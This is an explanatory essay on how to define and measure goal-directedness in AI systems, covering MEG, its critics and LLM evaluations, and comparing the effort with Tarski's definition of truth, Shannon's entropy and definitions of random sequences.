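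The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed. Shah suggested that less goal-directed systems could still be useful and might avoid some of the dangers. To test that suggestion, we need to know which systems are less goal-directed, and Shah relied on intuition for this.

### Why "optimal for some utility function" fails

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists often describe agents as maximising the expected value of such a function. One justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, explained in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). If an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions (for example, they don't run in a circle), the agent behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

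A definition of goal-directedness must exclude some systems. Calling a system goal-directed if its behaviour is optimal for some utility function doesn't meet this condition, because every system qualifies. For example, the behaviour of a robot that only twitches is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else. This "goal" is also useless for prediction, since we would have to know the next twitch before we could write down the function.

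Naming the goal in advance creates the opposite problem. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human players at Go, was plainly trying to win. But DeepMind's later program AlphaZero beat it, so AlphaGo did not play optimally. If only optimal play counts, AlphaGo did not have the goal of winning, and neither does any human player.

Adam Shimi proposed comparing a system with everything that reinforcement learning (training by reward) might produce for a given goal, including the results of short or poorly resourced training. For the goal of winning at Go, AlphaGo would be close to something in that set. Shah replied with the example of someone who likes sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter. If the comparison set contains only systems that have already encountered every situation, they all know the fruit is bitter, so tasting it counts as evidence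 against the goal of eating sweet things, even though that goal is why the person tasted it. A good definition should not count actions that result from ignorance as evidence that a system lacks a goal.

### Shimi's and Kosoy's criteria

Shimi posed the search for a definition as a constrained optimisation problem. The definition should be as close as possible to the main intuitions about goal-directedness, which researchers would first have to agree on. It must also satisfy two constraints that come from Shah's suggestion. Under the definition, less goal-directed systems must not all be trivial or uncompetitive, and they must avoid some of the safety problems, such as the tendency to seek resources.

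The search can succeed in two ways. Someone might find a definition that meets the constraints and fits the intuitions well, which would support Shah. Or every definition that meets the constraints might fit the intuitions badly, in which case the property that makes AI systems dangerous isn't really goal-directedness. Allowing for the second result is important because it is easy to make the safety claims true by definition. If someone defined goal-directed systems as those that seek resources, for example, less goal-directed systems would automatically be safe in that respect.

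To judge whether a definition fits intuitions, Shimi borrowed a test from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. Kosoy compares philosophy with science. A theory should be simple, so it can't merely list the familiar cases. It should also agree with intuition where intuition seems reliable, which means in simple, familiar or thoroughly studied situations. By this standard AlphaGo is a good test case, but an ant colony probably isn't. Researchers can then apply the theory to new situations and see whether its conclusions come to seem right after enough reflection.

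Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman later extracted five tests from earlier writing on goal-directedness:

- Goals must be something narrower than the set of all utility functions.
- Attributing a goal to a system should help to predict its behaviour, and should help more as the system becomes more goal-directed.
- A goal-directed system should adapt when its surroundings change.
- It should consider distant consequences, although hardly anyone outside AI safety asks for this.
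- It should pursue its goal efficiently, but need not be able to achieve it.

They offered these tests as a summary of other people's intuitions and did not endorse all of them. Shah would rather choose whichever definition makes the argument for AI risk work best. One reader added that if no definition makes the argument work, the argument is wrong.

Kosoy has also proposed a definition, which uses simplicity to exclude the twitching robot. Roughly, a system has goal-directed intelligence *g* if, for some utility function and set of prior beliefs, every program that does at least as well as the system is longer than the description of that function and those beliefs by at least *g*. The robot's own program does as well as the robot, and it is about as long as the list of twitches in the made-up utility function, so *g* is about zero. One drawback is that *g* can never exceed the length of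 the shortest program that behaves like the system, so a short program that pursues its goal very well would get a low score.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what the system does. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure it proposes, is how much attributing a goal helps us make that prediction.

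They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where it is, then moves left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

The first step is to describe how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave. If we assumed that it would always move towards the cheese, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis, and we would be back to the problem with AlphaGo. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level, they take the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that is as random as possible while still achieving it. This is the "maximum entropy" part, and it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. When there is only one decision, these policies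 have the form

P(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is the position of the cheese, d is the mouse's move, and the sum is over all possible moves d′. The number β determines how strongly the mouse favours better moves. A mouse with β = 0 moves at random, and a mouse with a very large β almost never makes a mistake.

The second step is to find the β that best predicts the mouse's actual moves. In this grid, the probability of moving towards the cheese is 1/(1 + e^(−2β)), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2.

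The last step is to score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50

Someone who knew nothing about the mouse's tastes would give each move a probability of ½ and score log ½ = −0.69. MEG is the best prediction's score minus this one, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, the best prediction is perfect and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69.

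The general definition adds up the same comparison over all of a system's decisions D:

MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | what D depends on) − log 1/|D| ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, |D| is the number of options at each decision, and the maximum is over the maximum entropy policies π* for the given utility function. AlphaGo should score high on this measure, because the hypothesis that it prefers winning moves predicts its play much better than chance.

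When we don't know which goal to test, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese. The class must not include functions of the system's own actions, because any system that never acts at random would get the maximum score for one of them. This excludes the twitching robot by restricting what goals can be about, whereas Kosoy's definition excludes it by penalising complicated goals. For the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would not be very informative.

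### Three proofs and an odd result

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG meets three desiderata, which they chose themselves.

The first condition is that the score does not change if we multiply the utility function by a non-zero number or add a constant. Utility scales are arbitrary, like temperature scales. A simpler method that always used β = 1 would fail this test. Its prediction for the mouse that always finds the cheese would score −0.13, and doubling the utilities would improve this to −0.018, although the goal would be the same.

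MEG is 0 for a system that acts completely at random and reaches its maximum for one that always takes the only optimal action. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.9 for ten such choices. MEG is therefore better understood as an amount of evidence than as a grade, and scores from problems of different sizes are not comparable.

The third is that MEG is 0 if the system's decisions cannot affect the utility. A mouse cannot be goal-directed towards the weather.

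But MEG also gives the same score to mice that seek the cheese and mice that avoid it.

| Mouse's behaviour | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | log 2 | 0.19 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Away from it 80% of the time | −log 2 | 0.19 |
| Always away from the cheese | −∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than random, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

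The odd result follows from the paper's first desideratum, which requires the score to stay the same for every non-zero multiplier. Multiplying by −1 turns a taste for cheese into a dislike of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem permits only positive multipliers. If the desideratum were also limited to positive multipliers, its whole justification would still hold and it would not force this result.

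In Levine's example of why the sign matters, someone connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it cools the room whenever the room is too cold. In a simple model with two temperatures and an on-off switch, the unsigned score is 0.69 both before and after the change. The unsigned score does badly on Shimi's test of adapting to new surroundings, since the thermostat no longer achieves its supposed goal and has not adapted.

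MEG also depends quite heavily on competence. In a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, an optimal policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8, while a policy that acted at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4. This is probably because serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones in MEG's models of behaviour, while the random actions were just as common next to the cliff as anywhere else. The difficulty of the task matters too, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying. When MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal to two, three and four squares, optimal policies scored 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9.

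### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments are variations on the mouse example.

In the first variation, there is no cheese, so every move has the same utility. Only one level of success is then possible, and the most random way to achieve it is to move at random. The prediction is therefore the same as the baseline, and MEG is log ½ − log ½ = 0, even for a mouse that always turns left. This result contradicts Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, which they base on the claim that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese in this case.

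Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour can get in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, but only because none is goal-directed towards it. A score of 0 means the same here as for the random mouse in the original grid. The reply would work only if MEG measured behaviour against the highest score available.

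Part of the objection survives. A mouse might search an empty grid because it wants cheese, just as a prisoner in a locked cell may want to get out. MEG is 0 for both. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence is not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. That is reasonable for a measure, but a definition that excluded the prisoner would be wrong. It would be better to ask what the mouse would do if there were cheese. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) treats such questions as part of the concept, because being goal-directed involves acting differently in different circumstances.

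Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the third desideratum covers this case, because someone could model the two routes as different states with the same utility. But MEG is still 0, since the argument about the empty grid applies whenever all policies have the same expected utility. The score changes only if we measure it with respect to the side the mouse passes on, in which case a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69.

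Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese, and they accept that MEG may already handle it. If the stone can only stay put, its highest possible score is log 1 = 0. But a small change to the model makes the stone a problem. Suppose the decision variable records whether an object moves left, moves right or stays where it is. A causal model can include this variable because someone could push the stone. The stone always stays, and the hypothesis that best predicts this is that it avoids cheese, which gives a probability of ½ to each of the two options that miss the cheese. MEG is then log ½ − log ⅓ = 0.41. The signed version gives −0.41 for a taste for cheese, but the score is 0.41 again if we consider all functions of whether the stone gets the cheese, because one of them favours missing it.

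So a stone can appear goal-directed simply because the modeller described it as having alternatives. MacDermott and colleagues had criticised a similar fault in an earlier definition by Kenton and colleagues (2023), which identified agents as systems that adapt when the mechanisms around them change. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the Kenton algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example only if the modeller labels certain variables as mechanisms, even though the models with and without those labels are essentially the same. To avoid this, whoever poses the problem could require a definition to classify a system the same way under any two reasonable descriptions of it. MEG improves on the earlier definition in this respect but does not fully meet the requirement.

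### Two mice and many kinds of cheese

In Rajcic and Søgaard's next example, two mice decide simultaneously, yet each observes the other's decision. This puts a loop in the causal graph, which MEG's framework doesn't allow. The loop comes partly from the description, since a mouse can't respond to a decision that the other mouse hasn't made yet. If we spread the moves over time, the loop disappears. We can then treat the second mouse as part of the first mouse's surroundings and compute MEG as before.

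This doesn't require solving the game between the mice, which Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. But the score holds only against that particular opponent. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese as a bluff, the move serves its goal only if the second mouse falls for it. And if the second mouse always gets to the cheese first, the first mouse scores 0 however hard it runs, which is the problem of the empty grid again.

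The hardest question here is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that moves toward cheese in a grid might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If all the cheese in the grid is cheddar, wanting cheese and wanting cheddar predict the same moves, so they get the same score. A grid with cheddar on one side and mozzarella on the other can distinguish the two goals. A mouse that always chooses the cheddar scores 0.69 for wanting cheddar and 0 for wanting cheese in general, because both moves lead to cheese. But any given set of tests will still leave some goals it can't distinguish.

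MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it eats the cheese, then its score for eating cheese is at least as high as its score for hunger, when all utility functions over each are considered. They see this as an advantage, because it means we don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. An agent that is goal-directed towards what happens next week must also be goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow. But for someone who wants to know what the mouse is *ultimately* after, it means that MEG will never give the more distant goal a higher score.

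No measure that uses only behaviour could fully solve this problem because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs. A mouse that goes left might want cheese and think it is on the left, or dislike cheese and think it is on the right. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in new surroundings from behavioural data alone, even assuming the agent uses a model of the world.

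### Effort relative to ability

AlphaGo lost to AlphaZero because it was the weaker player, not because it was trying less hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, build this distinction into their measure. They compare how well a model does with how well it could have done by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

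The three Rs are the average rewards of the model, of random actions, and of the best policy available at the model's level of ability. If random choices produce towers averaging 15 cm, the model is able to average 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16 cm, then its goal-directedness is 0.5. A clumsy model would still score 1 if it did as well as it could.

Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model is capable of by testing its abilities separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure the blocks as often as it likes with an imprecise tool. They first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate the towers it would build if its errors in the full task were the same size.

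Most of the tested models, which were current in early 2025, did worse than this on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of the models.

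This approach handles AlphaGo better than MEG does, but it assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model is careless even when it has only one block to measure, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that cuts corners because training taught it to finish quickly may be consistently pursuing a different goal, which the measure would miss. Unlike MEG, the measure gives no answer for the stone or the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that it might handle them. In both cases the best possible result equals the random result, so the formula divides 0 by 0.

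### Looking inside the system

Other definitions depend on how a system works internally. The AI researcher Richard Ngo lists six features of a goal-directed system: it understands that it is part of the world, considers many possible plans, chooses between them by their outcomes, is sensitive to large-scale or long-term effects, is unified in carrying out a single plan, and adapts the plan when circumstances change. A system could have all six and still fail at everything it tries. A thermostat has almost none of them, but Dennett was willing to attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats, so someone posing the problem should probably list the thermostat as an open case.

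A mechanistic definition could help with systems that behave well only because it currently suits them. It could also explain behaviour instead of only predicting it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) criticises Dennett's approach because we can predict what a system does by attributing beliefs and desires to it without learning what causes its behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there are goals to find inside a system. Two systems could pursue cheese through different internal mechanisms, so a test that works on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on things outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be directed towards cheese without representing cheese. These are good reasons for a definition not to require one particular internal structure, but they don't show that examining a given system's internals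 is useless.

Here Rajcic and Søgaard mainly criticise Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which counts a policy as goal-directed if it looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only a few situations. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. To show that this kind of approach fails, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance.

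This is fairly weak evidence. Raw weights are a particularly difficult place to look, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Also, sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense that matters for AI risk.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity while it carried out a task. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids of various sizes. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were not optimal in the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. When it made such moves, the model may often have been pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture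 of the grid.

Some of these matches must be coincidences, since in an open grid two of the four possible moves are often optimal. The model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers could change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, but only when they altered every layer at once, so it is unclear how much the model uses the map they found.

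In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. One could describe the key as a second, weaker goal or as a distraction from the only goal, and the intuitions Shimi collected don't clearly favour either description.

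### Is the choice of variables arbitrary?

Newer proposals add conditions such as stability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a test that Chiappetta and Mahari developed from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Its scale for purpose starts at 0, for systems with no representation of a goal and purely reactive behaviour. The test checks whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous, when someone tries to redirect the system, and over several turns of a conversation. A separate scale measures whether the system's reasoning is consistent. MEG does not require stability, since it only considers the situations in which someone measured the system. The lowest level of the purpose scale refers to an internal representation, as Ngo's list does, but the test looks for that representation in behaviour.

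Levine also describes a tradition in neuroscience that treats a goal as a probability distribution over what an agent would like to observe. An animal that "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to get warm. This unites goals and beliefs in one framework, but it doesn't by itself narrow the concept of a goal, because any bounded utility function of observations, however arbitrary, corresponds to such a distribution.

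Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model we chose for it. They accept such measurements as long as researchers make the modelling assumptions prominent. *The Veto Variable* replies that formal measures make the interpretation explicit, because they specify the objectives under consideration. This is a good reply to the charge of subjectivity, because two people who agree on the variables and the utility functions will get the same number, even if they disagree about whether the system is goal-directed.

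It does not tell them which variables to choose, and the stone scored either 0 or 0.41 depending on that choice. Shimi's constraints could help, because they connect the definition to a purpose. If the purpose is to find out whether a system will resist being switched off, the variables should include whether it stays on and what resources it controls. A high score for the system's own twitches would then be irrelevant.

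## When have stated conditions settled a definition?

Stating conditions has helped settle the definitions of a few concepts, though nobody has settled the definition of deception or goal-directedness this way. The logician Alfred Tarski used the method to define truth, and the engineer Claude Shannon used it to support a measure of uncertainty. Mathematicians also used it to define random sequences, which took about fifty years and several failed definitions.

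### Truth

When Tarski began this work in the late 1920s, many logicians were suspicious of the concept of truth, because ordinary reasoning about it can lead to contradiction. If the sentence "This sentence is not true" is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is.

In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), Tarski required a definition of truth to be formally correct and materially adequate. A formally correct definition follows the ordinary rules for definitions and uses the word "true", or related words such as "denotes", only if they are already defined. A materially adequate definition applies to the sentences we would ordinarily count as true.

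Material adequacy looks impossible to check, since we would apparently need a definition of truth to know which sentences to count. Tarski avoided the circle with sentences like this one:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The left side mentions a sentence, and the right side uses it to talk about snow. A definition is materially adequate if it implies a statement of this form for every sentence of the language. This condition is called Convention T.

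Statements like "'it is snowing' is true if and only if it is snowing" are so obvious that hardly anyone rejects them, which makes them good conditions for a definition of truth. Tarski had heard of a survey in which 90% of people agreed with that statement, but only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them. He gives no details of the survey, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But people can agree about the cases while disagreeing about the general formula meant to cover them.

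Convention T also settles every case. Suppose two definitions both satisfy it, and call the properties they define true₁ and true₂. "Snow is white" is true₁ exactly when snow is white, and it is true₂ exactly when snow is white, so it can't have one property without the other. The same argument works for every other sentence, so the two definitions have the same extension, even if they look nothing alike. We don't need to know which sentences are true. Nobody has counted the stars, but "The number of stars is even" is still true if and only if the number of stars is even. Someone who lists test cases for deception, by contrast, has to supply a verdict for each one, and the list doesn't settle any case that isn't on it.

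### What Convention T did not supply

It is easy to write a definition that satisfies Convention T for a very small language. In *Truth and Proof*, Tarski imagines a language with exactly 1,000 sentences. We can define a sentence as true if and only if it is "snow is white" and snow is white, or it is "grass is blue" and grass is blue, and so on through the whole list. Tarski accepted this definition as formally correct and adequate, though it is trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* notes that one of the four definitions in his original 1933 paper was of this kind.

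Most interesting languages have infinitely many sentences, so a definition of truth can't list them one by one. The general formula "for every p, 'p' is true if and only if p" doesn't work either under Tarski's treatment of quotation. He treated an expression in quotation marks as a single word with no grammatical parts, so the quoted "p" is just the name of a letter.

A better idea is to work out the truth of long sentences from the truth of their parts. This works for "snow is white and grass is green", which is true if both parts are. But it fails for "every number is even or odd". Taking away "every number" leaves something like "x is even or x is odd", which is neither true nor false because x doesn't stand for any particular number.

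Tarski solved this by first defining a different relation, satisfaction. The number 7 satisfies "x is odd". It also satisfies "x is even or x is odd", because it satisfies at least one of the two parts. "Every number is even or odd" is true if every number satisfies "x is even or x is odd". Defining satisfaction in terms of truth would be circular, so Tarski specified directly which objects satisfy the simplest expressions, then gave a rule for each way of combining them. A complete sentence has no x left to fill in, so either everything satisfies it or nothing does. Tarski defined a true sentence as one that everything satisfies.

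Tarski could use Convention T to show that his definition of truth was adequate once he had it. But he still had to invent the concept of satisfaction, which made the definition possible and does not appear in the convention.

The conditions also ruled some problems out. If a language can describe its own sentences and contains its own word for "true", applying Convention T to a sentence that denies its own truth leads to a contradiction. Tarski therefore defined truth for one language in another, richer language. He thought a definition for English could only be approximate, because English contains the word "true" and has no exact rules for what counts as a sentence.

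Philosophers still disagree about how much Tarski explained. Hilary Putnam objected in 1985 that "snow is white" would have the property Tarski defined in any possible world where snow is white, even if the sentence meant there that snow is green. Field, in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, observes that a name denotes whatever its users refer to. A definition like Tarski's records that the English word "snow" applies to snow, but not what English speakers did to make it apply. These objections are strong if we want to know how language connects with the world, but weaker against Tarski's own project, which was to define truth for languages whose sentences already have fixed meanings.

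Tarski wrote that he would not feel hurt if a future congress voted to reserve "true" for a different concept and call his "frue". He had evidence that his concept was useful, because he could use it to prove that a large class of mathematical theories contain true sentences that are not provable within them.

### Shannon's three requirements

Convention T worked because people already agreed that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and likewise for every other such sentence. There is no similar agreement about amounts of uncertainty. Suppose a message is one of three symbols, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Few people have any opinion about what number should measure our uncertainty before the message arrives.

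In 1948, Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set conditions on the measure as a whole. He called it H and required three properties:

- *Continuity*: H changes smoothly as the probabilities change.
- *Growth*: when all outcomes are equally likely, H is larger if there are more of them.
- *Grouping*: if we split a choice into two stages, the original H equals the H of the first stage plus the H of the later choice, weighted by the probability that we have to make it.

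In the example, we could first learn whether the message is the most common symbol, which has a probability of 1/2. If it isn't, we then learn which of the other two it is, and their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. We need this second stage only half the time, so grouping requires that

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

Shannon proved that only one kind of formula has all three properties:

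H = −K Σ p log p

K can be any positive constant, and its value sets the unit. With logarithms to base 2 and K = 1, the unit is the bit. The left side of the grouping equation is then 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459 bits. On the right side, H(1/2, 1/2) is 1 bit and H(2/3, 1/3) is 0.918 bits, so the total is 1 + ½(0.918) = 1.459 bits.

### Why only one formula works

The proof begins with equally likely outcomes. Let A(n) be the uncertainty of a choice between n of them. Choosing one of eight outcomes is the same as making three choices between two, so grouping implies A(8) = 3A(2). Similarly, A(2¹⁵) = 15A(2) and A(3¹⁰) = 10A(3).

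3¹⁰ is 59,049, which lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). The growth requirement therefore puts 10A(3) between 15A(2) and 16A(2), so A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times A(2). If we use 3¹⁰⁰ instead, the range narrows to between 1.58 and 1.59. Larger powers narrow it further, and the only ratio that always fits is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.585. The same argument works for any other pair of numbers, so A(n) must be K log n.

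Unequal probabilities follow by another use of grouping. Imagine six equally likely outcomes in groups of three, two and one. Choosing a group is a choice with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and we then choose an outcome within the group. The total uncertainty is log 6, so

log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log 3 + ⅓ log 2 + ⅙ log 1

In bits, H = 2.585 − 0.792 − 0.333 − 0, or about 1.459, as before. The same method works for any probabilities that are fractions, and continuity extends the result to the rest.

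The grouping requirement rules out most rivals to entropy. One rival is the probability that two independent messages would differ, which is 1 − Σ p². It meets Shannon's other requirements, since it changes smoothly and grows with the number of equally likely outcomes. But it fails the grouping requirement, because it equals 0.611 in the example while the two stages add up to 0.5 + ½ × 0.444 = 0.722. If Shannon had weighted the second stage by the square of its probability, the rival would have passed (0.5 + ¼ × 0.444 = 0.611) and his own formula would have failed. The weighting is therefore the assumption to examine if we doubt that entropy is the right measure. Shannon's choice is natural if we care about the average uncertainty that remains after the first stage, but that is a decision about what we want to measure.

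MacDermott and colleagues proved that their measure of goal-directedness meets three desiderata, but these narrow the choice of measure much less than Shannon's requirements do. The square of their measure would also meet all three, whereas Shannon's requirements leave only the choice of unit open.

*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* describes entropy as the quantity that "uniquely meets the natural requirements". Shannon put much less weight on the theorem, writing that it was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and that the real justification of his definitions would be their implications. One implication is a limit on how far we can compress a message. If a source keeps producing the three symbols independently, with their probabilities unchanged, a long message needs about 1.46 bits per symbol on average, while a code that gives each symbol a two-bit label needs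 2. This result would make entropy important to engineers even if nobody had thought of the grouping requirement.

Shannon had also narrowed the problem before he stated any requirements. He set aside the meaning of messages, because the engineer's system has to transmit them regardless. He estimated that English prose has about half the entropy that the same alphabet allows, so a page of random letters carries about twice as much "information" as a page of English. That result would be absurd if he had been trying to measure how much a reader learns.

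### Random sequences

A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce 1010101010 as 1101000110, yet most people would call the first sequence less random. In 1919, the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a definition of an individual random sequence, which he took to be infinite to keep the mathematics simple. He wanted such sequences to be the subject matter of probability theory, as lines and planes are of geometry (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*).

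Von Mises set two conditions for a sequence of coin tosses to be random. The proportion of heads must approach a fixed limit, and it must approach the same limit in any subsequence that a gambler could select by a rule. The rule may use the earlier tosses to decide whether to bet on the next one, but not the next toss itself. A sequence that alternates heads and tails fails the second condition because a gambler who bets on heads only after tails will always win.

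The difficulty was deciding what counts as a rule. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence*, Church describes what happens if every mathematical function counts. For any given sequence of heads and tails, some function selects exactly the heads. Nobody could find that function without already knowing the sequence, but it exists, so the sequence fails the condition. No sequence is then random unless its limiting frequency of heads is 0 or 1.

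Several authors tried to avoid this by allowing only simple rules, such as betting after a particular run of results. The resulting definition was too broad, because one can calculate, term by term, a sequence that passes every such test, and von Mises refused to call a predictable sequence random.

In the 1930s Abraham Wald found a way between the two extremes by showing that for any list of rules, even an infinite one, some sequences pass every rule on it. A sequence of fair tosses has probability zero of failing any given rule, so it also has probability zero of failing at least one rule on the list. In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed using the rules that someone could compute, arguing that a gambler can't use a system without a way to calculate its next bet.

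Church could make this exact because he had recently proposed a formal definition of calculability. Two other definitions, one based on Alan Turing's imaginary computing machines, had turned out to cover the same functions. Church took Turing's result as strong support for his definition.

But Jean Ville had already found a counterexample, which he published in 1939. He showed that for any list of selection rules, some sequence passes them all, with heads making up half of the tosses in the limit, even though heads never fall behind tails. With a real coin, the lead would almost certainly switch between heads and tails again and again. Ville's argument also works for any longer list, so the fault was in the idea of selecting subsequences and could not be fixed by adding or changing rules.

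Ville gave the gambler more freedom. A gambler may vary the stakes and bet on either side, as long as the bets are fair and the gambler never goes into debt. If V(x) is the gambler's money after the results x, fairness requires that

V(x) = ½ (V(x followed by heads) + V(x followed by tails))

For example, someone with 8 coins who bets 2 on heads will have either 10 or 6, which average 8. Mathematicians call such a function a martingale. A sequence fails if some strategy makes the gambler's money grow without limit, and Ville's counterexample fails in this way.

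### Martin-Löf's definition

In *The Definition of Random Sequences*, Martin-Löf (1966) defined randomness using statistical tests. A test of a coin's fairness at the 1/8 level has at most a 1/8 chance of rejecting a sequence of tosses from a fair coin. Martin-Löf required a test to work at every level 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and required that a computer program be able to list the results that lead to rejection at each level. A sequence is random if no test rejects it at every level.

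One test uses only the even-numbered tosses. It rejects a sequence at level 1/2ᵐ if the first m of those tosses are all tails, which happens in one out of every 2ᵐ sequences. With 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it rejects 101010… at every level. Other tests correspond to the standard laws of probability, including a law that Ville's counterexample violates.

No sequence could pass every conceivable test, because for each sequence there is a test that rejects only that sequence. Restricting the tests to those a program can carry out avoids this problem. Martin-Löf also proved that one of these tests is universal: it is as strict as any other apart from a fixed shift in the level, so a sequence that passes it passes them all.

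A further result seems better evidence that Martin-Löf had found the right definition. For a coin that might be biased, he required only that the heads come in irregular places, and assumed nothing about how often they come. He then proved that the proportion of heads must approach a limit, which von Mises had needed to assume.

Martin-Löf's definition also conflicts with von Mises's view that an event could happen now and then even if its proportion tends to zero. Under the definition, such an event never happens. Martin-Löf suggested that von Mises had strained "his seldom failing intuition" to protect his own definition, which may be true, but von Mises could have made the same criticism of Martin-Löf.

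### Tests, programs and bets

Another way to define randomness is by compression. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov measured the complexity of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a string of a million alternating digits. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and Kolmogorov proposed calling these strings random.

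Martin-Löf showed that tests and compression are nearly equivalent for finite strings. Suppose the universal test rejects a string of 1,000 tosses at level 1/2¹⁰⁰. It rejects at most 2⁹⁰⁰ strings of that length at that level, and a program can list them, so we can identify the string by its place on the list. This takes about 900 digits instead of 1,000. Conversely, there are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 900 digits, so fewer than one string in 2¹⁰⁰ has such a program. Rejecting every string that we can shorten by more than 100 digits is therefore a test at that level.

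By the corresponding definition for infinite sequences, a sequence is random if there is a constant c such that, for every n, any program that prints the first n terms has at least n − c digits. No sequence meets this condition under Kolmogorov's original measure, so mathematicians had to change the measure, for instance by not allowing one program to be the beginning of another. With that change, the sequences that meet the condition are exactly those that are random in Martin-Löf's sense. *Equivalent characterizations of partial randomness for a recursively enumerable real* (2008) states this theorem.

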